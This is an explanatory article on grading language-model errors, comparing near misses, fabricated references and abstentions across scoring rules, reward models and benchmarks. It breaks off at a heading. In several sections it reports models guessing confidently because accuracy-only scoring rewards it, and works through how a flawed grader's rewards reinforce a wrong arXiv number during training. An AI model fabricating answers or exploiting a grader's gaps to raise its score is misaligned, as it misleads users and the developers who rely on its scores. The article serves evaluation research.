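# Grading near misses and outright fabrication in language model outputs

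## Kinds of wrong answer and how they are graded

Language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue a text in a likely way, sometimes produce fluent falsehoods, usually called *hallucinations*. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to plausible falsehoods in general, including both a slightly wrong date and a book that does not exist. Researchers disagree about whether a grader should treat those two errors alike. This matters because developers use grades to compare and train models.

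### Six answers to one question

Suppose a user asks a model which paper introduced the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, and wants the paper's arXiv number too. (arXiv is an online repository where researchers post papers, and it gives each paper a number.) The paper is *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Ashish Vaswani and seven co-authors, and its number is 1706.03762. The model might give any of these answers:

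- The correct answer: Vaswani and colleagues, "Attention Is All You Need", 1706.03762.
- A misspelt author: the same reference, with "Vashani" for "Vaswani".
- A swapped number: the right authors and title, with 1706.03726, where the last two digits have changed places.
- An invented title: the right authors, with "Sequence Transduction by Attention Alone" and a made-up number.
- An invented paper: "Recurrence-Free Networks for Translation", by Dorval and Petrie, again with a made-up number.
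- "I don't know."

The misspelt author and the swapped number are *near misses*, wrong answers that closely resemble one particular right answer. The invented paper is a *fabrication*, an answer that presents something that does not exist and does not correspond to any particular real item. "I don't know" is an *abstention*.

The arXiv number is an *identifier*, a string that picks out one item, as DOIs, court case numbers and diagnosis codes do. A misspelt name still points to the person, but a number with one wrong digit can point to a different item. The digits 1706 stand for June 2017, and the digits after the point count that month's submissions, so papers with neighbouring numbers share nothing except roughly when they arrived. On one page of arXiv's astrophysics listing, *Authors and titles for June 2017*, five papers have numbers one digit away from the Transformer paper's. They include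 1706.03764, a study of star formation in galactic disks, and 1706.03752, a study of the frame rate that people need to operate machines remotely on a planet's surface. The swapped number, 1706.03726, falls inside the same run but not among the astrophysics papers, so it very probably leads to an unrelated paper in some other field. A user who followed it would then land on a real paper about the wrong subject and see no error message.

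### Where the line blurs

People make near misses too. *BERT vs GPT for financial engineering* (2024) credits the Transformer to "Vashani et al", and anyone who knows the field can tell that this means Vaswani et al. With dates, it can be unclear whether there is an error at all. One online bibliography lists Vaswani's *Attention is all you need* under 2023. The paper first appeared in June 2017, but its latest version is from August 2023, so a grader with "2017" on the answer sheet would mark the entry wrong, while a bibliographer who dates papers by their latest version could defend it.

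The invented title is the hardest case to grade, because the model may have garbled the name of the right paper or made up a paper and attached famous authors to it. A near miss has to resemble a particular correct answer, and two careful graders could disagree about whether this one does. If the model had given the arXiv number 1706.03762 alongside the false title, most graders would probably lean towards garbling, since the number would still lead the user to the right paper.

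Real answers are mixed in the same way. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three models, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and gave the year as 2002. DeepSeek and Llama gave two other titles, dated 2005 and 2007. The dissertation is real, but all three titles were invented. It dates from 2001, so ChatGPT's year was off by one and Llama's by six. Whether ChatGPT's answer is a near miss depends on how much weight the grader gives to the title and the year.

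Published classifications of hallucination are of limited help in separating near misses from fabrication. The most common one distinguishes *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from *extrinsic* ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. A swapped number and an invented paper are both extrinsic. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) comes closer by listing "incorrect facts" and "fabricated entities/information" separately, but it also gives a formal definition, taken from an earlier paper, that does not distinguish them. The definition assigns every question *s* a single correct output *f(s)*. A model hallucinates if, however much it is trained, its output still differs from *f(s)* on at least one question. By this definition, a swapped digit is as much a mismatch as an invented paper, and so, read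 literally, is "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues also divide all plausible outputs into valid ones and errors, with nothing in between, but they count honest abstentions as valid. These formal choices suit proofs about whether errors will occur, but they leave open how heavily to penalize any given error.

*A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hallucinations from ordinary mistakes by how the answer arises. A hallucination involves confident generation without foundation, and an ordinary mistake does not. Both can produce the same incorrect output, so the review lists telling them apart among the field's open difficulties. By that test, the swapped number could be either. The model might have learned the right number and slipped, or it might have produced digits in the right format without any basis for them.

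### Measuring a model and changing it

A grade is a number assigned to an answer, and developers use grades to evaluate or train a model. In an *evaluation*, they give the model a fixed set of questions, grade its answers and average the grades, without changing the model. In *training*, the grade becomes a *reward*, a number that the training procedure adjusts the model to increase.

A grading rule meant only for measurement can end up shaping how models behave. According to Kalai and colleagues, developers optimise models to do well on prominent tests, and most of those tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that scheme, a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty.

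Gao and colleagues describe three typical stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns language patterns and general knowledge from unlabelled text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from examples of instructions and good responses. Rewards usually enter in the third stage, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains the model to increase a reward derived from human judgements. Gao and colleagues point out that supervised examples carry no explicit signal about what the model must not write, whereas RLHF can make undesirable output less likely. The choice of penalty therefore has its most direct effect during RLHF.

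The reward has to come from somewhere, and one common source is a *reward model*. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model to give every answer a score *r*, so that differences in score predict the choices people made. In the standard formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

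When answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that people will choose A is 50%, and when A's score is 2 higher, it is about 88%. Once trained, the reward model can score new answers without human raters, but its ability to tell answers apart is limited by the comparisons used to train it. If the people comparing answers never looked up an arXiv number, they had no reason to prefer 1706.03762 to 1706.03726, and the reward model has little chance to learn the difference.

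A *verifier* scores an answer by checking it against something. For the Transformer question, a program could look up the arXiv number, compare the title and authors listed there with those in the answer, and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A program that tests only whether the number exists would probably pass the swapped number, and one that requires identical spelling would reject "Vashani".

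The training loop is much the same whatever the source of the reward. The model answers a question several times, with some randomness so the answers vary, and the grader scores each answer. In a common version, the training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make answers that scored above the group average slightly more probable and those below it slightly less. The loop then repeats with the updated model. The correct reference may affect this process only through the scores.

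### Why a grading mistake costs more in training

Suppose a model gives the correct answer 10% of the time, the swapped number 30%, the invented paper 40% and "I don't know" 20%. Its grader never looks up numbers, so it accepts the swapped number. It therefore passes 30 of every 70 wrong answers, a *false positive rate* (the share of wrong outputs that a grader accepts) of about 43%.

If this grader is used for measurement, it gives a score of 40% when the true score is 10%. That is a bad error, but only the score is wrong, and anyone who kept the answers can correct it by looking up the references.

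Suppose the same grades are used as rewards and, for simplicity, each round of training doubles the weight of every accepted answer relative to the rejected ones. After five rounds, the model gives the swapped number 72% of the time and the correct answer 24%. Its reported score is now about 96%, and the gap between that and its true score has grown from 30 points to 72. If the grader had rejected the swapped number, the same five rounds would have raised the correct answer to 78%.

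Real training is messier than this, and the faulty reward did do some good. Correct answers rose from 10% to 24%, mostly because the model cited the invented paper less often. But the model still gave three swapped numbers for every correct one, as it had before training, because both earned the same reward. The problem may also spread to other references, since the same weights produce them. Regrading the old answers would no longer fix the problem, because training has already changed the model. The developers would have to retrain it or go back to an earlier copy.

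### Four scoring rules

Under a *flat penalty*, every wrong answer loses the same number of points, however close it is to the correct one. A correct answer might earn one point, an abstention zero, and anything else minus one. If the penalty is zero, this becomes the scheme that Kalai and colleagues describe, where "I don't know" scores the same as an invented paper. Someone still has to decide whether a misspelt name makes an answer wrong. The table below counts it as wrong.

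Graders usually penalize near misses more lightly by giving *partial credit*, which scores some wrong or incomplete answers between fully right and fully wrong. If the credit is positive, a near miss scores higher than an abstention, and the table uses this version. A more cautious version would score a near miss above a fabrication but below "I don't know".

A third rule gives the heaviest penalties to errors with the lowest *detection rate*, the share of wrong outputs that a grader or reader recognises as wrong. The table is based on a hypothetical reader who knows the field a little and looks nothing up. This reader would be quickest to suspect unfamiliar authors and an unfamiliar paper. The reader could easily miss one odd letter in a name, and would not suspect the swapped number, because everything that can be judged by eye is correct. The order would be different for other readers.

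The last rule ranks errors by *severity*, the damage an error does to whoever relies on the answer. Someone who wants to read the paper would lose almost no time to a misspelt name and perhaps a minute to a swapped number, since a search for the title still works, but could waste an afternoon looking for the invented paper. That person would rank the errors in the same order as partial credit does. A program that downloads papers by number never uses the author's name, so a misspelt name does no harm, but all three answers with a wrong number leave it without the right paper. The table shows the ranks for the program, with 1 as the best and ties sharing a rank.

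| Answer | Flat penalty | Lighter for near misses | Heavier for errors people miss | By damage (download by number) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Misspelt author | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Swapped number | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Invented title | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Invented paper | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

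## The case for one penalty for all wrong answers

The flat penalty is the simplest of the four rules to apply. Someone who favours it can accept that a swapped number and an invented paper are different mistakes and still want both to receive the same penalty. The argument for it is that an identifier with one wrong digit is useless or misleading, any scale of closeness is arbitrary, and points for coming close reward a model for guessing.

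### An identifier that is slightly off

Identifiers work by exact match, so the seven correct digits out of nine in the swapped number don't help a user find the Transformer paper. The error can also be harder to notice than a made-up number that belongs to no paper, which produces an error message.

This reasoning is sound for an identifier that someone uses on its own. It is weaker when the answer also includes the title, because the user can search for that instead. It fails for a harmless misspelling such as "Vashani", because taking a full point for one wrong letter in a surname would be hard to defend. In practice, the people who write grading instructions count answers with such misspellings as correct.

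### Three grades and what they forgive

Many recent tests of factual knowledge follow SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with one agreed answer each. A second language model compares each answer with a reference answer and assigns one of three grades (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). An answer is *correct* if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. It is *incorrect* if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even if it is hedged. Anything else is *not attempted*, including "I don't know" and incomplete answers that don't contradict the reference answer.

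One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. If a model names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too, its answer counts as incorrect. When Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers, 100 from each grade, they disagreed with the grader on two of them.

The instructions treat all incorrect answers alike but are lenient about what counts as correct. A misspelt name passes "if it's clearly the same name", and a number has to match only to the last significant figure of the reference answer. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the test to 1,000 questions and gave numerical answers their own acceptable ranges. These allow an error of about 1% for most medium-sized quantities and 5% for very large ones, but none for counts up to 50 or for specific identifiers.

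Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 questions on specialist subjects such as law, medicine and software. They kept SimpleQA's leniency about names and rounding, but added that a section number, version number or other numeric identifier "must match EXACTLY". They also added a fourth grade, *partially correct*, for accurate answers at the wrong level of detail. These examples come from the three sets of rules:

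| Rules | Reference answer | Model's answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Hyung Won Chung | Hyoong Won Choong | Correct |
| Wei and colleagues | 120k citations | 115k | Correct |
| Wei and colleagues | 120k citations | 113k | Incorrect |
| Haas and colleagues | 8,282 volunteers | 8,333 | Correct |
| Jackson and colleagues | 24.8 million Btu per ton | 25 | Partially correct |
| Jackson and colleagues | NumPy version 1.5.0 | 1.5 | Incorrect |

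Most of the tolerance here is in the definition of a correct answer. This suggests that a flat penalty is most defensible when the grader first decides which deviations are harmless, counts those as correct, and penalizes all other deviations equally. "Vashani" would then pass, while the swapped number and the invented paper would receive the same penalty.

### Measuring closeness

A grader that gives credit for closeness needs a way to measure it, and different measures rank the same wrong answers differently. Suppose a model gives one of three wrong numbers for the Transformer paper. The star-formation paper's number, 1706.03764, has one wrong digit and is two places away in the month's submissions. The swapped number, 1706.03726, has two wrong digits and is 36 places away, although a typist could produce it with a single slip. The number 1705.03762 has one wrong digit but is about a month's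 worth of submissions away. The swapped number ranks last by wrong digits and 1705.03762 ranks last by places, though all three lead to the wrong paper.

Some measures also reward very little knowledge. A model that had learned only that the paper appeared in June 2017 could output 1706.00001, the first number of that month, and match five of the nine digits. Credit for each correct digit would give that answer more than half marks.

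A flat penalty still leaves arbitrary lines between right and wrong answers. Under SimpleQA's rules, an answer of 115k citations is right and 113k is wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, that difference of 2,000 citations changes the score by two points. When Haas and colleagues rewrote the numerical answers as ranges, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions.

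The grading instructions are not always consistent either. Wei and colleagues' instructions count 1.75 metres as correct for a height of 1.73 metres, despite the rule about significant figures. Jackson and colleagues' instructions count 100.2 million as correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but 28.1 million as only partially correct when the reference answer is 28 million.

The distinction between a wrong answer and an abstention has also changed. If a model lists three possible pairs of names for Barack Obama's daughters without choosing one, Wei and colleagues count the response as incorrect, while Haas and colleagues count it as not attempted. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), which describes a Korean version of SimpleQA, reports that the original test's grader too readily marked wrong answers as not attempted. Under a flat penalty, those errors would receive no deduction. Adding examples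 of such mistakes to the grader's instructions raised its agreement with human experts on this distinction from 75% to 98%, although the check covered only one model's answers.

So the charge of arbitrariness is fair, but it also applies to the flat penalty. The advantage of the flat penalty is that it requires fewer decisions. Designers must define what counts as right and what counts as abstaining under either scheme, but partial credit also requires them to set a penalty for every distance from the truth.

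### Why scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

Most tests score accuracy alone, so errors and abstentions both earn nothing. A model with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by answering, so it should answer however small *p* is. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine score errors and abstentions this way. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, and they suspect that "I don't know" could still score below a passable answer that contains hallucinations.

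Models often face this choice because they cannot work out some facts, such as birthdays, from others. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Paper numbers are probably similar, since only a paper's date gives much clue to its number. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues add that some questions are unanswerable for any model, but that a model can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

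The choice of score can change which model looks better. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) compares models on 2,104 factual questions, using SimpleQA's grades plus an "unknown" grade for when the grader is unsure. OpenAI's o3 had higher accuracy than its GPT-5, answering 57.0% of the questions correctly against 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of the time, against 1.9% for o3, and was right more often when it did answer (64.3% against 58.2%). If each correct answer had earned a point and each wrong answer had lost one, GPT-5 would have scored about 25 points per hundred questions and o3 about 16.

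Wei and colleagues tried to balance the two goals with an *F-score*, which combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of its attempts that are right. The score is twice the number of correct answers divided by the sum of the number of questions and the number of attempts. They acknowledge that a model can still raise this score by guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure.

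The formula rewards even less certain guesses. An abstention adds one to the denominator, while an attempt adds two, plus two to the numerator if the answer is right. On a long test, guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the model's F-score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4%, so it would have gained on average from any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right.

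### A penalty tied to confidence

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and charging *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point and an abstention zero. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying the expected score for answering by 1 − *t* leaves *p* − *t*, so the expected score is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. At 0.75 the penalty is 3, although the 2025 paper misprints it as 2. A threshold of zero gives no penalty, so the score is ordinary accuracy.

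Researchers have written the same rule on different scales. Kalai and colleagues returned to it in *Nature* in 2026, and there, as Moon reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), they reward abstention instead of penalizing errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a third scale. With a threshold of 0.75, the scores are:

| Version | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
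|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues, 2025 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Kalai and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |

On every row, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state the rule, with wording that begins "Answer only if you are > t confident". Some human exams publish their penalties, as India's JEE does and the American SAT once did. If a test keeps its penalty secret, models can't adjust to it, and their ranking will depend on whether the penalty is harsh enough to favour cautious models over bold ones. If the question states the threshold, a single model could adjust to it and come first at every setting, so the exact value would matter less and developers could agree on one more easily. Kalai and colleagues would put these instructions in the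 main benchmarks, because developers could ignore a few specialized hallucination tests.

So far, models have not followed such instructions well. Jackson and colleagues told each model that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer, and scored wrong answers at minus one. In November 2025, GPT-5 at its "high" setting tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it did not get right. Claude 4.1 Opus came first overall with 36% accuracy because it made fewer errors. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth.

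Moon tested numerical thresholds on 12 versions of four small open models. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models were evidently responding to the explicit option to abstain rather than to the threshold.

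Moon then told the models how likely a given answer was to be right, so they did not have to estimate this themselves. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they scored 0.04. These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so they are a poor guide to the strongest ones. Moon reports that in the 2026 *Nature* study, four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than if they had always abstained.

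These results suggest that announcing a penalty is not enough, though they do not undermine the mathematics of the rule. The penalty may have more effect when developers use it to choose between models or to train them.

The argument shows that a wrong answer should score less than an abstention, but it doesn't show that all wrong answers should score the same. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call the division into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy". They say that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm, but that this is impractical because harm depends on the question, the application and the users.

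### What credit for a near miss does to guessing

To see whether unequal penalties really encourage guessing, give near misses a score of their own. Suppose that a model, if it answers, has a probability *p* of being exactly right, *q* of producing a near miss and *r* of producing a fabrication. These add up to 1. A right answer earns 1 point, a near miss earns *c* and a fabrication loses *L*. The average score for answering is

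*p* + *cq* − *Lr*.

Abstaining scores zero, so answering is better when *p* + *cq* is greater than *Lr*. The near-miss score *c* can be negative, and the flat penalty is the case where *c* equals −*L*.

Suppose the model has partly learned the Transformer paper's number, with *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.3, and a fabrication loses one point. Under the flat rule, answering scores 0.2 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. If a near miss earns half a point, answering scores 0.2 + 0.25 − 0.3 = 0.15, so the model should answer even though it will give the wrong number four times out of five.

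| Score for a near miss (*c*) | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (flat penalty) | −0.60 | Abstain |
| −0.5 | −0.35 | Abstain |
| 0 | −0.10 | Abstain |
| 0.2 | 0 | Neither |
| 0.5 | +0.15 | Answer |

The switch comes at *c* = 0.2. Even if a designer halved or removed the penalty for near misses, this model would still do best to say "I don't know".

A model with *p* = 0.4, *q* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.1 would behave differently. Answering scores −0.2 under the flat rule but +0.05 if near misses lose half a point, so the lighter penalty turns an abstention into a guess. But with that penalty, and fabrications losing at least as much, answering can beat abstaining only if the model has more than a one-in-three chance of being exactly right. If near misses lose nothing, there is no such minimum. If they earn credit, answering can beat abstaining even when the model has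 no chance of being exactly right, provided it comes close often enough.

A designer can therefore penalize the two errors differently without encouraging guesses below a chosen confidence threshold *t*. The penalty for the mildest error has to be at least *t*/(1 − *t*), and worse errors can have larger penalties. For example, if near misses have a penalty of 1 and fabrications a penalty of 3, no model gains by answering when it is less than 50% likely to be right. So the claim about guessing is a good argument against giving wrong answers positive credit or very small penalties, but it does not show that all penalties must be equal.

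To follow the flat rule, a model needs only an estimate of its chance of being right. Under unequal penalties, it also needs to know what kind of error it is likely to make. The models in Moon's experiment made little use of even their estimated chance of being right when they had it available.

### Progress that a flat score cannot show

The main objection to a flat penalty is that it can hide improvement. Suppose one model gets 10% of references right, nearly right another 10% of the time, and invents the remaining 80%. Its successor also gets 10% right, but 80% of its answers are near misses and only 10% are inventions. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, both models average −0.8. Yet the second model usually gives a reference close to the right one, and a user who searched for the title could often find the paper.

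*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that right-or-wrong scoring loses information. It compares ordinary accuracy with six other ways of scoring multiple-choice tests, using 31 models. One of the six, negative marking, applies the same penalty to every wrong answer. With four options, a wrong answer loses a third of a point, so a blind guess scores zero on average. In another, elimination scoring, the model lists the options it would rule out. It gets credit for each wrong option on the list, but scores zero if the list includes the right one.

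Negative marking ranked the models in much the same order as accuracy did. Elimination scoring changed the ranking more than either negative marking or rewording the ordinary instructions did. It could also help separate models with similar accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions on which most of the models scored well.

Partial knowledge therefore seems measurable, and accuracy does not capture all of it. But ruling out wrong options is different from giving an answer that is close to the right one. A multiple-choice test also supplies a short list of wrong answers, so graders don't have to invent a scale of closeness. A different ranking of models is also not necessarily a better one. The method that most often came closest to users' preferences between models let a model try again after being told that its answer was wrong.

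A supporter of the flat penalty can answer the objection by proposing that the evaluator publish the shares of correct answers, near misses, fabrications and abstentions, but still penalize every error equally. Readers would then see the second model's improvement, and neither model could raise its score by giving nearly correct answers. Jackson and colleagues similarly count partially correct answers separately but score them at zero.

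Reporting four numbers works for evaluation, because people can read four as easily as one, but training usually needs a single reward. If a model answers a hard question wrong eight times, a flat penalty gives all eight attempts the same score, so a procedure that compares each attempt with the group average treats near misses and fabrications alike.

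## The case for a lighter penalty on near misses

Suppose two of those eight wrong attempts give the Transformer paper's authors and title with the wrong year, and the other six name papers that do not exist. A reader could still find the paper from either of the first two, but not from the other six. Supporters of a lighter penalty want the score to reflect this difference, because a near miss contains part of the right answer and a reader can often correct the rest.

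A developer can also learn about the model from the wrong year. A model that gets everything but the year right has learned most of the reference and may need only a little more training or a way to look up dates.

A lighter penalty need not encourage guessing, as long as it stays large enough, but the grader needs a way to measure how close the answer was. Benchmarks have used such measures for years, and most work well on the kind of answer they were designed for.

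### Counting wrong characters

The *edit distance* between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. In *Scene Text Visual Question Answering*, Biten, Tito and colleagues (2019) used this distance to score answers to questions about text in photographs, such as where a train is going or what a sign says. A model that found the right sign but misread one letter would score zero under ordinary accuracy.

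Their score has the unwieldy name *average normalised Levenshtein similarity*, or ANLS. To grade one answer, divide its edit distance from the reference answer by the length of the longer string, and call the result *NL*. The score is then

1 − *NL* if *NL* is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

If a question has several accepted answers, the closest one is used for scoring. The benchmark's overall score is the average across questions. "Vashani" differs from "Vaswani" by one letter in seven, so *NL* is 1/7 and that answer scores about 0.86.

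The 0.5 cut-off is meant to separate misreading the text from choosing the wrong text. Biten and colleagues reasoned that a model with half of the answer wrong had probably picked the wrong words from the image. The cut-off is a rough guide. One of their questions asks for the exit number on a street sign, and if the answer sheet listed only "Exit 2", the answer "2" would score zero because five of the six characters are missing. Their answer sheet avoids this by listing both versions.

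ANLS is still in use. *ViInfographicVQA* (2025), a test about Vietnamese infographics, keeps its formula and cut-off. *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* (2025) reports ANLS as the official measure for two older tests, DocVQA and InfographicVQA.

But the results are absurd for arXiv numbers. The swapped number, 1706.03726, differs from 1706.03762 in two of its ten characters (counting the point), so it scores 0.8. The star-formation paper's number has one wrong digit and scores 0.9, even though neither number helps a reader find the Transformer paper.

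Eight matching characters out of ten in the swapped number are some evidence that the model has partly learned the string, just as a nearly correct reading is evidence that a model looked at the right sign. The argument from partial knowledge therefore applies here, and a developer who wants to know what a model has learned might reasonably record the 0.8. The argument from usefulness does not apply, so someone scoring the model on whether its references work should not record it.

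### Margins for numbers

For quantities, it makes more sense to measure the size of the error than to count wrong characters. Tests that ask models to read charts usually accept a number if

|answer − reference| / |reference| ≤ 0.05.

If the right value is 200, an answer of 191 is 4.5% off and passes, while 189 is 5.5% off and fails. A margin is reasonable because anyone reading a bar chart has to judge heights by eye. Answers inside the margin get full marks, with no partial credit for those outside it. Like SimpleQA's rules on rounding, the margin widens the definition of a correct answer.

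*ChartAgent* (2025) lists ChartQA, PlotQA, ChartBench and several other chart projects that use the 5% margin. It also reports results at other margins; wider ones raised the scores but left the same system in first place. The 5% margin was still in use in September 2026, when *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) applied it to numerical answers from three chart tests.

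A 5% margin is too loose for years, since it would accept 1908 when the correct answer is 2008. *ChartQAPro* (2025) therefore requires an exact match for years, keeps the 5% margin for other numbers and uses ANLS, a measure of string similarity, for text.

Some newer benchmarks set a separate margin of error for each question. *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests the analysis of biological data, accepts a cell count within 50 of 1,374,915, because competent analysts can filter the cells in slightly different ways. A 5% margin would have allowed an error of almost 69,000 cells. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, allows a margin only if the answer sheet states one. Under its instructions, 0.12 is wrong when the answer is 0.125, although the 5% rule would accept it. Haas and colleagues allow no margin on 44% of their numerical questions.

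Both measures give misleading scores when a grader applies them to the wrong kind of answer. The price in this table answers a question from Biten and colleagues about the cost of a kilogram of bananas. The wrong answers are made up.

| Right answer | Model's answer | ANLS score | 5% rule | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $11.98 | $12.00 | 0 | Accept | Two cents |
| $11.98 | $71.98 | 0.83 | Reject | Six times the price |
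| 2008 | 2009 | 0.75 | Accept | One year |
| 2008 | 1908 | 0 | Accept | A century |
| 1706.03762 | 1706.03726 | 0.80 | Accept | A different paper |

If a grader treated arXiv numbers as decimals, the 5% rule would accept every paper from 2017 in place of the Transformer paper.

Partial credit is much easier to defend for quantities and dates than for arbitrary identifiers, because a slightly wrong quantity or date can still be useful. Someone planning a shopping budget can use $12.00 almost as well as $11.98, and a reader who has the year wrong by one will still look in roughly the right place. But an arXiv number with one wrong digit leads to something other than the intended paper.

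### Codes arranged in a tree

Diagnosis codes are identifiers too, but they are not arbitrary. The tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10) arranges its codes in a tree, so codes that begin alike usually stand for related conditions. J11.1, for example, stands for one form of influenza. It belongs to category J11 (influenza from an unidentified virus), within the block J09–J18 (influenza and pneumonia) and the chapter J00–J99 (diseases of the respiratory system).

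*Dr. Assistant* (2026) turns this tree into a simple scale:

| What the two codes share | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole code | 1.0 |
| The first four characters | 0.8 |
| The first three characters | 0.6 |
| The same block | 0.4 |
| The first letter | 0.2 |
| None of these | 0 |

If the correct code is J11.1 and the model outputs J18.9, an unspecified pneumonia, the score is 0.4 because the two codes share a block. A migraine code scores zero because it begins with G.

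Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *H-DDx*, measure overlap instead. They expand each code into a set that also contains everything above it in the tree. The influenza set is {J11.1, J11, J09–J18, J00–J99} and the pneumonia set is {J18.9, J18, J09–J18, J00–J99}. Precision is the share of the model's set that also appears in the correct set, and recall is the share of the correct set that also appears in the model's. Here both are 2/4. The final score combines them as

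2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives 0.5. The migraine again scores zero.

The method also works for lists of diagnoses. Lim and colleagues gave 22 models 730 synthetic patient cases and asked for five possible diagnoses for each. The usual flat measure records only whether the patient's actual diagnosis is on the list. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen3-32B tied at 76.3% on that measure, and their hierarchical scores differed only slightly, 32.4% to 33.0%. MediPhi, a model adapted for medicine, moved the most, from 20th place on the flat measure to 2nd on the hierarchical score.

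The new ranking is not clearly better, though. MediPhi's lists left out the patient's actual diagnosis in a third of cases, against about a sixth for Claude Sonnet 4, which came first on both measures. The flat measure also checks for a single diagnosis, while the hierarchical one compares the model's whole list with a reference list, so some of MediPhi's rise may come from the other diagnoses on its lists rather than from credit for near misses.

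The best evidence that near misses are repairable also comes from medical coding. In *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, Yuan, Strong and colleagues (2025) asked models to assign codes to outpatient notes using the American version of ICD-10, which has about 72,000 billable codes. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall. With a simple prompt, the best model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 43.0 when codes had to match exactly and 53.8 when a match two levels up the tree was enough, so a fair number of its errors were in the right family.

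Yuan and colleagues then used the wrong codes as starting points. For each code a model produced, they looked up its close relatives in the tree and the codes that the official index links to it. This usually gave a few dozen candidates, and a model then reread the note and chose among them. This raised F1 by up to 16 points. An invented diagnosis from an unrelated chapter would have sent the search to the wrong part of the tree.

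The repair worked because the model still had the patient's note to check the candidates against. A reader can likewise use the title to check possible corrections to a reference with a swapped number. With the number alone, the reader could try every number one slip away and still have no way to recognise the right paper.

Codes that are close together in the tree can also differ greatly in what they mean for the patient. Yuan and colleagues' own example of a near miss is I11.0 in place of I11.9. Both codes mean heart disease caused by high blood pressure, but I11.0 is for patients with heart failure and I11.9 is for patients without it.

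An older study, *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2024), shows that near misses and inventions can overlap. The researchers gave models the official description of a medical code and asked for the code. GPT-4 did best, getting 33.9% of 15,950 ICD-10 codes exactly right. To measure partial accuracy, the researchers counted the longest run of correct characters, which was at least three characters long in 86.5% of GPT-4's wrong codes. But 18.5% of its wrong codes did not exist. These shares add up to 105%, so at least 5% of the wrong codes were both close to the right code and made up.

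In a study by Soroush and colleagues, two physicians on the team read a sample of the results. They judged about 11% of GPT-4's 46 wrong ICD-10 codes in the sample equivalent to the right code and 13% correct but too general. The researchers still concluded that the models were unfit for medical coding without further work.

Those results, published in *NEJM AI* in April 2024, are now out of date. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* reports that extra training on codes and their descriptions raised exact matches from under 1% to 97%. On real clinical notes, after further training, 69.2% of codes matched exactly and 87.2% were in the right category. Giving models a list of candidates helps too. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, a search engine supplied possible codes for short clinical phrases, and 28 of 33 models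 reached an F1 above 0.8 on a smaller classification used in primary care.

### True answers with less detail

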